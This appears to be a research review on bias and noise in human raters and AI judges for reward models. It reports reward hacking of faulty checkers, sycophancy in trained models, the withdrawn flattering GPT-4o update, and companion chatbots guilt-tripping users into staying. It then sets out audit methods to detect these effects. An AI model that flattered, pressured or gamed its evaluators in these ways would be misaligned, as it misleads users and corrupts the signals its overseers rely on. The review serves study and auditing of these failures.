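The clearest experiments use automatic checkers in place of human raters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic and added errors to the program that marked the answers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final performance. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text that ended in an arbitrary number. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but stopped improving too early. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports accuracy of 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

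Egashira and colleagues also found that training could collapse even when the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at the start. The model hardly ever produced the trigger at first, so a developer who tested the checker on ordinary outputs would have thought it accurate.

A bias in human raters is usually weaker than a trigger word that always works. Gupta and Joshi report that the models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. This is somewhat reassuring about training directly on individual verdicts, but probably less so about training through a reward model. A reward model learns the raters' average preference, so if flattery sways only some of them, the model will give flattering answers a smaller bonus every time.

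Random errors can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and conclude that an error's structure matters more than its rate, but they also describe limits to this. In one study, a model trained with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped scored 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% without flips. A different model collapsed with 30% flipped.

Reward models trained on preference labels seem to tolerate random errors fairly well too. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that randomly corrupting a quarter of the labels left a reward model competitive with one trained on clean labels. But *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that a reward model still ranked answers by length after half its labels were swapped at random, which leaves no information about what raters preferred. A reward model trained on such labels may therefore acquire a preference from another source,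 and an AI system could exploit that preference as well.

### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies in conversation. In PluriHarms, which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built, 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar texts that the same person had rated, and called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

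By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. But an appendix reports 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity cut-off, 55% of them inconsistent, so it isn't clear how common inconsistency is there. The PluriHarms figure includes pairs that raters should have scored differently, such as a description of children tormenting a cat and a more graphic one. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score. Among the prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points.

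Only three pairs of prompts fell into that group:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

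The app and reactor prompts produced large differences about equally often. The app differences almost cancelled out, as they did in the group that saw the same answer twice, but the second reactor wording lowered the average rating by 15 points. Someone who wanted a dangerous request to look safer could therefore use that wording on most groups of raters. This change in the average is better evidence of an exploitable bias than the one rater who gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0.

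It is still only one pair of prompts, and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so we can't know how many of the large differences would have appeared without rewording.

PRISM does contain identical repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater scored the same reply from the same model at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35. They judged that in 25 cases the rater had no real opinion. One person, for example, gave 89 and then 15 to a correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache. They attributed 14 cases to preferences the rater had made up on the spot, and 4 to confusion or inattention, such as giving 47 and then 1 to a chatbot that only repeated the question. In the last case, the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

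These categories are interpretations, since nobody asked the raters why their scores changed. The 44 cases also can't serve as the control in the 200-rater example. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because the scores differed, so they don't show how often people gave the same score twice.

They also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of reworded prompts. The average ratings differed by 17.7 points between wordings, and the difference was statistically significant for one pair. But only two participants (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more. Two people could hardly produce an average difference that large, so the survey adds little evidence.

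### Does removing inconsistent raters change the majority?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the more inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To identify these raters, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. They measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. The more consistent raters, those below the median on this ratio, gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than those above it. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency.

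But scores can vary within a theme without being inconsistent. Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful. A rater who gives a harmless question about child safety 5 and a request for help with grooming 95 has judged both well, yet looks less consistent than a rater who scores everything about children at 90. The ratio may therefore partly measure how well raters distinguish between prompts, in which case removing raters with high ratios could make the verdicts worse.

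The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a simulation with panels of five raters, the majority verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts when the panels included only the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they included only the less consistent half. The headline figure of 18.7% seems to add these together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. If so, removing the inconsistent raters would flip the verdict for about 11% of prompts. Similarly, 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would raise the average by about half as much.

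Many of these prompts were also close calls, because Li and colleagues chose more borderline prompts than extreme ones. A developer could learn how much of the flipping comes from inconsistency by also removing half the raters at random and counting the flips. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether filtering raters in this way would improve a reward model.

### When a whole pool of raters shifts together

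A rater's mood or tiredness looks like a source of occasion noise, which should average out over many labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain when it might not. In their model, a rater in state $s$ gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y \mid s)$, and the preference in the training data is an average over the states that raters were in:

$$\bar{p}(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big)\right]$$

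Here $\sigma$ is the same function that turns reward differences into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. In a simpler version, raters provide a fraction $f$ of the labels under strain, and strain raises the probability of preferring $y$ from $p_0$ to $p_0 + \delta$. The average becomes

$$\bar{p} = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0 + \delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

If some states raise the probability and others lower it by the same amount overall, the effects cancel as the dataset grows. But when one state is common and mostly moves the probability in one direction, the shift $f\delta$ remains however many labels the developer collects, even if the raters work independently.

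Shared conditions can also make raters' verdicts correlated. If raters work in clusters of $n$ people whose verdicts have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of raters overstates the amount of independent information by a factor of $1 + (n-1)\rho$. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes it harder to measure.

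In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, strain affects 20% of labels and moves them by 15 percentage points, so $f\delta$ is 3 points. The preference rate for an evenly matched pair then moves from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.12. Fine-tuning can enlarge this effect. Under ideal optimisation, it multiplies the odds that the language model produces the favoured response rather than the other by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\lambda$ were 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

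This is a hypothesis with an audit plan, and nobody has measured the effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the numbers for illustration. They predict that raters under prolonged strain will favour replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support, but most of the evidence they cite about strain comes from content moderators rather than people who compare AI answers. Their proposed pilot study would measure the style of three versions of a language model, but they acknowledge that it couldn't show that the raters' state caused any difference. The evidence that passing moods change verdicts is generally weak, which is a reason to expect a small $\delta$, though we can infer little from it about the effect of months of distressing work.

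If strain shifts a rater's verdicts, having the rater judge the same answer twice won't necessarily reveal it, because a rater under the same strain both times may give the same distorted verdict. Agreement between raters doesn't rule out the shift either if they all work under the same conditions. To detect it, a developer would have to assign raters at random to lighter and heavier workloads and compare their verdicts on the same answers.

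## What if the AI's output itself changes the evaluator's state?

A heavy workload affects a rater but doesn't come from the answer, so a developer can vary the two separately. But an answer can also make the rater feel alarmed, hurried or proud, and that feeling may then affect the verdict. Psychologists call such feelings integral, as opposed to incidental states such as an unrelated mood or tiredness.

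Suppose an AI system tells an office manager, "Your supplier's price rises by 2% on Friday. Don't be the one who lets the team down. Sign today, before it's too late." Before reading this, some raters sit quietly and average 1 on a 10-point scale of alarm, while others watch a tense film and average 4. After reading it, both groups average 8, and 75% of each group approve of the advice. Because approval is the same in both groups, comparing them doesn't reveal that only 45% would approve if the message gave just the price rise and the advice to sign.

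In the earlier notation, let $s_0$ be the rater's state before reading and $h(s_0,c,d)$ the state afterwards. The probability of acceptance is then

$$J\big(c,\,d,\,p,\,h(s_0,c,d)\big)$$

An auditor who varies raters' moods before they see the output changes only their initial state, $s_0$. If the output largely determines how raters feel by the time they decide, their verdicts will hardly change. To detect the output's effect, the auditor has to vary the output, let the feeling fade before raters decide, or measure the feeling directly.

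### Do raters reward agreement?

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them regardless of merit. To investigate its origins, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed a dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. The study described pairs of responses by 23 features and estimated how well each predicted which response people preferred. Other things being equal, people preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs. But a reward model also favoured truthful responses, so agreement was only one of several influences.

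*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets, including the Anthropic one. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Some of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a preference for responses that agree with people who are right.

Raters may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether models are already sycophantic before training on human feedback. It also cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training made sycophancy worse.

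A rater's preference for agreement doesn't show that flattery changed the rater's state, because someone hired to compare answers to another person's question isn't the one being flattered. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest that such a rater might favour agreement because it seems more supportive, or because the rater shares the user's mistaken belief. They conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own prompts. If they are right, feedback from ordinary users is riskier than labels from independent raters.

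### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the update based on the users' reactions.

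This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who has just read a compliment can click thumbs-up before finding out whether the advice was good.

### How flattering advice affects people's judgment

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether flattery changes what people think of their own conduct. They first gave 11 AI models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. (Newer models may behave differently.)

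In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read an AI reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the forum. Those who read an endorsement rated themselves about 2.1 points more in the right on a 7-point scale, and 1.3 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot, and the corresponding differences were about 1.0 and 0.5 points. An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that participants in both experiments rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality.

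The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies, with some warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Tone did not significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. An auditor who removed the warm language but left "you did nothing wrong" in place would therefore have missed the effect.

The flattering replies may have worked partly by leaving out reasons. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that these replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view. The experiments don't show how much of the effect came from this omission and how much from the pleasure of being told one was right.

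*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence about the role of feelings. Its five studies, with 3,075 participants, found that most people who could choose among AI response styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not for the quality of its advice. A developer could ask raters separately about the advice and about feeling understood, though the higher quality ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that the feeling could still affect answers about quality.

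More flattery doesn't always win more approval. In the user studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants were less satisfied with an objective AI persona (3.76 out of 5 on average) than with a baseline version or either of two sycophantic ones. But the baseline had the highest average ratings for both satisfaction (4.41) and trust.

### When does training enlarge a small bias?

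Shapira and colleagues work out when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. Let $q$ be the share of a model's replies that agree with the belief before training, and $q'$ the share afterwards. With the reward $r$ and the penalty strength $\lambda$ defined as before, ideal optimisation gives

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\lambda} \mid \text{agrees}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\lambda} \mid \text{corrects}\right]}$$

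Agreement becomes more common if the last fraction is greater than 1. When the penalty is strong enough to keep the model close to its original behaviour, this happens if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. With a weaker penalty, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can make agreement more common even if corrections score higher on average.

In an invented example, raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. If the model originally agrees with the false belief in 20% of its replies and $\lambda$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4 and raises the share of agreeing replies to 65%. If the model originally agrees in only 1% of replies, the share rises to 7%. Training therefore adds fewer agreeing replies when the model seldom repeats the user's mistake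 to begin with.

A majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee this outcome. Suppose raters compare one agreeing reply with ten equally common corrections. They prefer it to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but to the tenth, which is unusually convincing, only 1% of the time. The agreeing reply wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the Bradley-Terry model's average reward difference depends on the average log-odds, which are

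$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -0.09$$

The corrections therefore have a higher average reward than agreement, and light training makes agreement less common. A small bias towards agreement matters less if the model can also produce some corrections that raters find overwhelmingly better.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

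### Emotional pressure in companion apps

An AI system can influence people by making them feel guilty, angry or curious, as well as by flattering them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied chatbots designed for friendship, romance or emotional support. They had a language model play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times in each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure. In the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, none did.

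They then tested five such replies on 1,161 people who had each chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes. After saying goodbye, people could leave or continue for up to 10 more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of the replies and rated their intention to stop using the app from 0 to 100. The table shows the averages.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Further messages | Intention to stop using the app |
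|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Promises to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |

The promise of "one more thing" kept people longest. They rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it didn't make them significantly more likely to want to quit. Asking raters whether they would use the app again could therefore miss the most effective tactic.

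Statistically, curiosity helped explain the effect of "one more thing", and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five kinds of pressure. They didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. In about 75% of the 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave. A developer who treated extra messages as approval would be rewarding the system for making users angry.

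These experiments measured how long people stayed, so they are only indirect evidence about how people judge quality. Waiting to hear "one more thing" can also be reasonable, since a speaker who says this usually has something to add. The tactic exploits that expectation if nothing worthwhile follows.

### How an auditor could detect the effect

The simplest approach is to remove the emotional passage and keep the facts. In the supplier example, the auditor would give some raters only the price rise and the advice to sign. The 30-point fall in approval would then be evidence that the pressure had worked, provided the rewording was otherwise neutral. This is harder with flattery, because "you did nothing wrong" is both a comfort and a claim. An auditor can vary the claim and the tone separately, as Cheng and colleagues did. But changing the claim changes the content, so a different verdict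 would no longer be evidence of an exploit.

The auditor could also ask for a second verdict two days later, when the alarm has faded. Rereading the original message might revive the feeling, so raters should see only a plain list of its claims the second time. Another group should read the plain list both times, to show how much delay alone changes verdicts. If approval falls from 75% to 57% in the first group and from 45% to 43% in the second, about 16 points of the original effect have faded.

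The first group would still be 14 points more favourable. Some of those raters might just be repeating their first verdict. The auditor could check this by having other raters read the full message but not judge it until later. All the raters should judge whether signing was wise as of the day of the message, because the advice might be out of date by the time they judge it.

Another precaution is to give a plain summary to a second rater with no stake in the matter. The first rater shouldn't write the summary, because they might pass on their alarm. The second rater should also avoid taking the user's side. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery shifted people's sense of being right at least as much when they imagined someone else's dispute as when they discussed their own, though the experiments differed in other ways. A summary also won't protect a second rater who shares the user's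 mistaken belief.

Finally, the auditor can measure alarm as a mediator, a step through which the message affects the verdict. Suppose the emotional passage raises alarm by 5 points, and each extra point of alarm is associated with 4 percentage points more approval among raters who read the same version. The 30-point effect then divides as

$$30 = \underbrace{5 \times 4}_{\text{through alarm}} + \underbrace{10}_{\text{other routes}}$$

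This calculation assumes that alarm causes approval. If some raters were alarmed because they already found the argument convincing, the 20 points would be an overestimate.

Researchers also have to measure the right feeling. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues estimated that curiosity accounted for 6 or 7 of the extra seconds people stayed after the promise of "one more thing". The same promise had added about 80 seconds in their earlier experiment, so curiosity, as they measured it, seems to explain only a small part of the effect. Participants recalled their feelings after the conversation, which might have made the measurements less accurate.

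An auditor could instead ask raters about their feelings just before the verdict. But the question might weaken the feeling's influence, as mentioning the weather apparently did in Schwarz and Clore's telephone interviews. Asking only half the raters would show whether the question changes the verdicts.

### When alarm or praise is deserved

These methods can show that a feeling affected a verdict, but not whether it should have. Suppose an AI system warns two towns that their tap water contains dangerous bacteria, and the warning is true in only one of them. Raters in neither town can test the water. In each town, 80% approve an immediate order not to drink it after reading the original warning, and 55% approve after reading a version in flat, technical language, so the audit gives the same result for the true warning and the false one.

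If we call an emotion legitimate when it fits the facts, we bring back the question of merit, which the invariance test was meant to avoid. By this standard, fear is legitimate when it is in proportion to a real danger, and pride when it fits a real achievement. Let $e$ be the alarm that a message produces and $e^*$ the alarm that the facts warrant, so that $e - e^*$ is the unwarranted part. An auditor can estimate $e$ by asking raters how they feel, but $e^*$ depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In the water example, that is most of what the rater had to judge.

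The auditor also can't assume that the calmer version leads to the right verdict. "The bacterial count exceeds the permitted limit" is accurate, but it could leave readers less alarmed than they should be. An AI system might win approval by describing its own dangerous mistake in this kind of language, in which case removing the emotion would make the verdict worse.

The same difficulty affects attempts to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for replies that agree with the user when the user's belief is false. To apply it, someone must know which beliefs are false. A penalty for all agreement would also penalize the appropriate agreement that *From Preference Data to Personalization* found among the preferred responses.

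An auditor can sometimes answer an easier question instead of judging a decision's full merits. For example, they can check whether the supplier's price really rises on Friday without deciding whether the contract is a good idea. If the price isn't rising, the urgency is unjustified, whatever the contract's other merits.

The auditor can also test the system on cases that experts have already judged. If the system praises 90% of good essays and 85% of poor ones, and half the essays are good, then its praise raises the probability that an essay is good only from 50% to about 51%. A student who feels proud after reading that praise has gained almost no evidence that the essay is good. Cheng and colleagues' Reddit posts allow a similar test, with the forum's verdict in place of expert grades.

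This works less well when the only available standard is other people's opinion. If someone asks an AI system whether they treated their brother fairly and it reassures them, an auditor can't decide whether the reassurance is fitting without deciding whether the person treated him fairly.

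## How would an audit of rater verdicts be designed?

Software testers have long had to check results without an answer key. In 1998, Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's answers to related questions are consistent. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234, but knows that it equals the sine of π − 1.234. If a program gives clearly different values for the two, at least one is wrong.

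In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues applied similar ideas to language software in a testing method called CheckList. Its invariance tests make a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as replacing one city with another in a message to an airline, and check that the program's rating of the message stays the same. Its directional tests make a change that should affect the output in a known way. For example, adding an insult to the message shouldn't make the program rate it as friendlier. An audit of raters needs both kinds of test.

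### Fixing the content

Suppose an AI system argues that a hospital can safely let an AI assistant move patients' appointments without staff approving each change. Raters have to decide whether to accept the argument. The auditor starts by listing its claims:

1. In a trial of 2,000 changes, the assistant made 6 that would have delayed urgent care.
2. An automatic check stopped all 6.
3. The trial used a random sample of last year's requests.
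4. The hospital will keep the automatic check switched on.

Every neutral version must make these four claims with the same confidence, and a panel confirms this before any rater sees the versions. The auditor also writes a broken version in which the check stopped only 2 of the 6 errors. Raters who follow the argument should accept the broken version much less often than the neutral ones.

The question must also be precise. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can answer consistently while judging the wrong thing, so repeating the question won't reveal the misunderstanding. "Is this argument good?" carries the same risk, and a better question would be "Does this argument justify letting the assistant move appointments without approval?"

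Raters should be able to answer "can't tell" as well as yes or no. Evidence for this comes from AI judges, language models that assess other models' outputs. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined a common shortcut that reads a judge's choice from the first word it would produce. Some judges don't always start with their choice, and forcing a reading in those cases returned whichever answer came first. This could add 42 points to the measured preference for a position while barely changing the judge's accuracy. Making undecided raters choose could also create an order effect. The auditor can count "can't tell" as not accepting.

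### Choosing what to vary

| Version | What changes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Baseline for the others |
| Plain | Neutral rewording | Decides pass or fail |
| Reordered | The 6 errors come first instead of last | Decides pass or fail |
| Broken | The check stopped only 2 errors | Shows whether raters notice content |
| Hurried | Original or plain version with a time limit | Helps explain a failure |
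| Side by side | Original next to another argument for the same conclusion | Helps explain a failure |
| Delayed | Raters judge the plain list of claims two days later | Helps explain a failure |

The audit's result depends only on the plain and reordered versions, because a rater can have good reasons to change a verdict when given a time limit, a second argument or a delay.

Auditors could adapt a precaution from *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of AI judges by researchers at Meta. The researchers worried that even a careful paraphrase might change what a safety policy means, so they instead added a random string of 64 characters to the judge's instructions and told the judge to ignore it. For human raters, the auditor could change the document number printed above the argument. If the acceptance rate then changed by more than chance would explain, the experiment itself would probably be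 flawed.

Software should assign raters to versions at random, and all the groups should work during the same hours so that tiredness affects them equally.

### Showing one rater both versions

The auditor can show each rater both the original and the plain version, or give the versions to separate groups. Showing both to the same raters removes differences in strictness from the comparison, so the auditor needs fewer raters to detect an effect. But a rater who sees both may recognise the argument and repeat the first verdict to look consistent.

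Some raters also have to see the original twice, as a control. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons, though the sample was small.

A high rate of agreement can also mislead. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) warns that the usual measure of agreement for AI judges does not correct for chance. The warning applies to people too, because a rater who accepts 90% of arguments at random will give the same argument the same verdict twice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

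Showing each version to a separate group of raters avoids the problem of memory. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) did this in *Same Words, Different Judgments* to compare ratings of AI answers in text and in audio, so that experience with one format couldn't affect ratings of the other. But separate groups don't show which raters would have changed their verdict on the other version.

A reasonable compromise is to give each rater a randomly chosen version, record the verdict, and show a second version after some unrelated work. The first verdicts provide a clean comparison between groups. The second verdicts roughly show how many raters change their minds. Memory of the first version may distort that estimate, but it doesn't affect the comparison between groups.

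### How many raters?

Suppose 80% of raters accept the original and the auditor wants to detect a fall to 70%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of raters needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84\,(0.16+0.21)}{0.10^2} \approx 290$$

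Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two acceptance rates, 1.96 reflects the risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 reflects the chance of detection. Detecting smaller effects takes many more raters. A fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 per group.

Showing every rater both versions could considerably reduce the number of raters needed. If 17.5% would accept only the original and 7.5% would accept only the plain version, the net fall is again 10 points, and about 195 raters would be enough, instead of 580 in two groups. But if half the raters who would have changed their verdict repeat their first one instead, the fall shrinks to 5 points, and an audit with 195 raters would detect it only about half the time.

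The original, plain, reordered and broken versions need 1,160 raters in total. If each rater took 15 minutes and earned $12 an hour, the rate Broukhim and colleagues paid, the audit would cost about $3,500 in pay. If only specialists on $150 an hour could judge the argument, the pay would come to $43,500.

Testing whether a time limit increases the effect of wording by 10 points requires a larger sample, with four groups of about 600. The auditor has to compare two differences, each with its own sampling error. An auditor with a limited budget should probably measure the effect of wording first.

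### Why "no significant difference" isn't a pass

Suppose a smaller audit uses 100 raters per group, and acceptance falls from 80% to 72%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of about 4 points to a fall of about 20, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but the wording might still have had a large effect. If auditors treated this result as a pass, recruiting fewer raters would make a pass more likely.

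An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on stability. The auditor first chooses a margin $m$, the largest change that would be acceptable. The test then assumes that the true change is at least that large, and the argument passes only if the data rule this out. If $\hat\Delta$ is the observed fall and $SE$ its standard error, passing requires

$$-m < \hat\Delta - 1.645\,SE \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat\Delta + 1.645\,SE < m$$

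In other words, the whole 90% interval has to lie within the margin. (The interval is 90% because the test checks for a rise and a fall separately, each with a 5% risk of error.)

In the invented example near the start, argument A fell from 80% to 78% with 100 raters per group. The interval for that change runs from a rise of 7.5 points to a fall of 11.5, so the argument wouldn't pass with a margin of 10 points. With 290 raters per group, the same percentages give an interval from a rise of 3.6 points to a fall of 7.6, and the argument passes. If wording makes no difference, an argument has about an 83% chance of passing with 290 raters per group.

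A large audit can also find a difference that is statistically significant but too small to matter. If 5,000 raters per group show a fall of 3 points, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the argument still passes if the audit's margin is 10 points.

The right margin depends on how the developer will use the verdicts. A 10-point margin may be tolerable for a single decision that most raters support, but it is too wide for preference labels if the same feature recurs across the dataset, since optimisation can enlarge even a 3-point shift. However, a 3-point margin would require about 3,000 raters per group.

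The auditor should write down the margin, the main comparisons and the rules for excluding raters before seeing any verdicts. An argument fails if the whole interval for a fall lies beyond the margin. If the interval includes the margin, the result is undecided, and the auditor needs more raters.

### Looking at the direction of change

Suppose the hospital audit produces these results, with 290 raters per group and a margin of 10 points:

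| Version | Accepted | Fall from original | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | | | |
| Plain | 62% | 18 points | 12 to 24 | Fails |
| Reordered | 78% | 2 points | −4 to 8 | Passes |
| Broken | 41% | 39 points | 33 to 45 | Raters notice the change |

The raters respond strongly to the facts, but they also accept the argument more often in its original wording than in the plain wording. The auditor should look for the phrase responsible and check that the plain version isn't just harder to read. If the plain version had instead raised acceptance by 18 points, the original wording would have made the argument less persuasive, and the AI system would have gained nothing from it.

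The auditor has to retest raters who rejected the argument as well as those who accepted it. If the auditor retests only those who accepted it, every change of mind lowers acceptance, even when the change is random.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, show how much the choice of which answer a challenge favours can affect the reversal rate. They had two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, judge pairs of answers and then challenged the verdicts. When the challenge always favoured the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts reversed. When they chose which answer to favour without regard to the first verdict, 19.4% reversed. The challenges unsettled the judges but didn't steer them towards the favoured answer, which they ended up with no more often than after a neutral request to reconsider.

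### What happens when AI judges get the opposite question?

Auditing AI judges is much cheaper than auditing people. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models a question and its negation, such as "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?" A model that gives the same answer to both has contradicted itself.

The test used 1,000 items each for truthfulness, toxicity and grammar. Another 300 items covered whether a reply gave usable help with a forbidden goal, which a user can sometimes get by "jailbreaking" a model. The table shows the percentage of contradictions for four of the judges.

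| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 |

GPT-5-mini had the lowest average of the 14 models, and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the highest. The Llama models tended to answer yes, while OpenAI's tended to answer no. Qwen 2.5 14B was consistent on grammar but gave contradictory answers on most of the toxicity questions, so an auditor can't assume that a judge who is stable on one task will be stable on another.

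The lowest rates may be mostly random variation. GPT-5 contradicted itself in 5.8% of cases on average, and in *Jagged Judges* it changed its verdict in 4.6% of exact repeats. That study used harder items, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show why an audit needs to include exact repeats even when the rater is a machine.

### Swapping the order of two answers

The most common audit of AI judges swaps the order of two answers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) traces the practice to Zheng and colleagues (2023) and calls a change in the preferred answer a position flip. In *Jagged Judges*, reordering two opposing arguments changed 1.9% to 6.4% of verdicts, depending on the judge. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which had models decide legal disputes, reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials.

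Even the direction of a model's order bias isn't fixed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer it saw first on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, the same model chose the same position in both orders in 300 cases, and it chose the second position in 273 of them. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's order bias once and subtract it from later results.

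Telling a judge to avoid position bias may not help. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey found that eight models together chose the second response about 61% of the time. With one style of label, the instruction raised that rate by over 5 percentage points.

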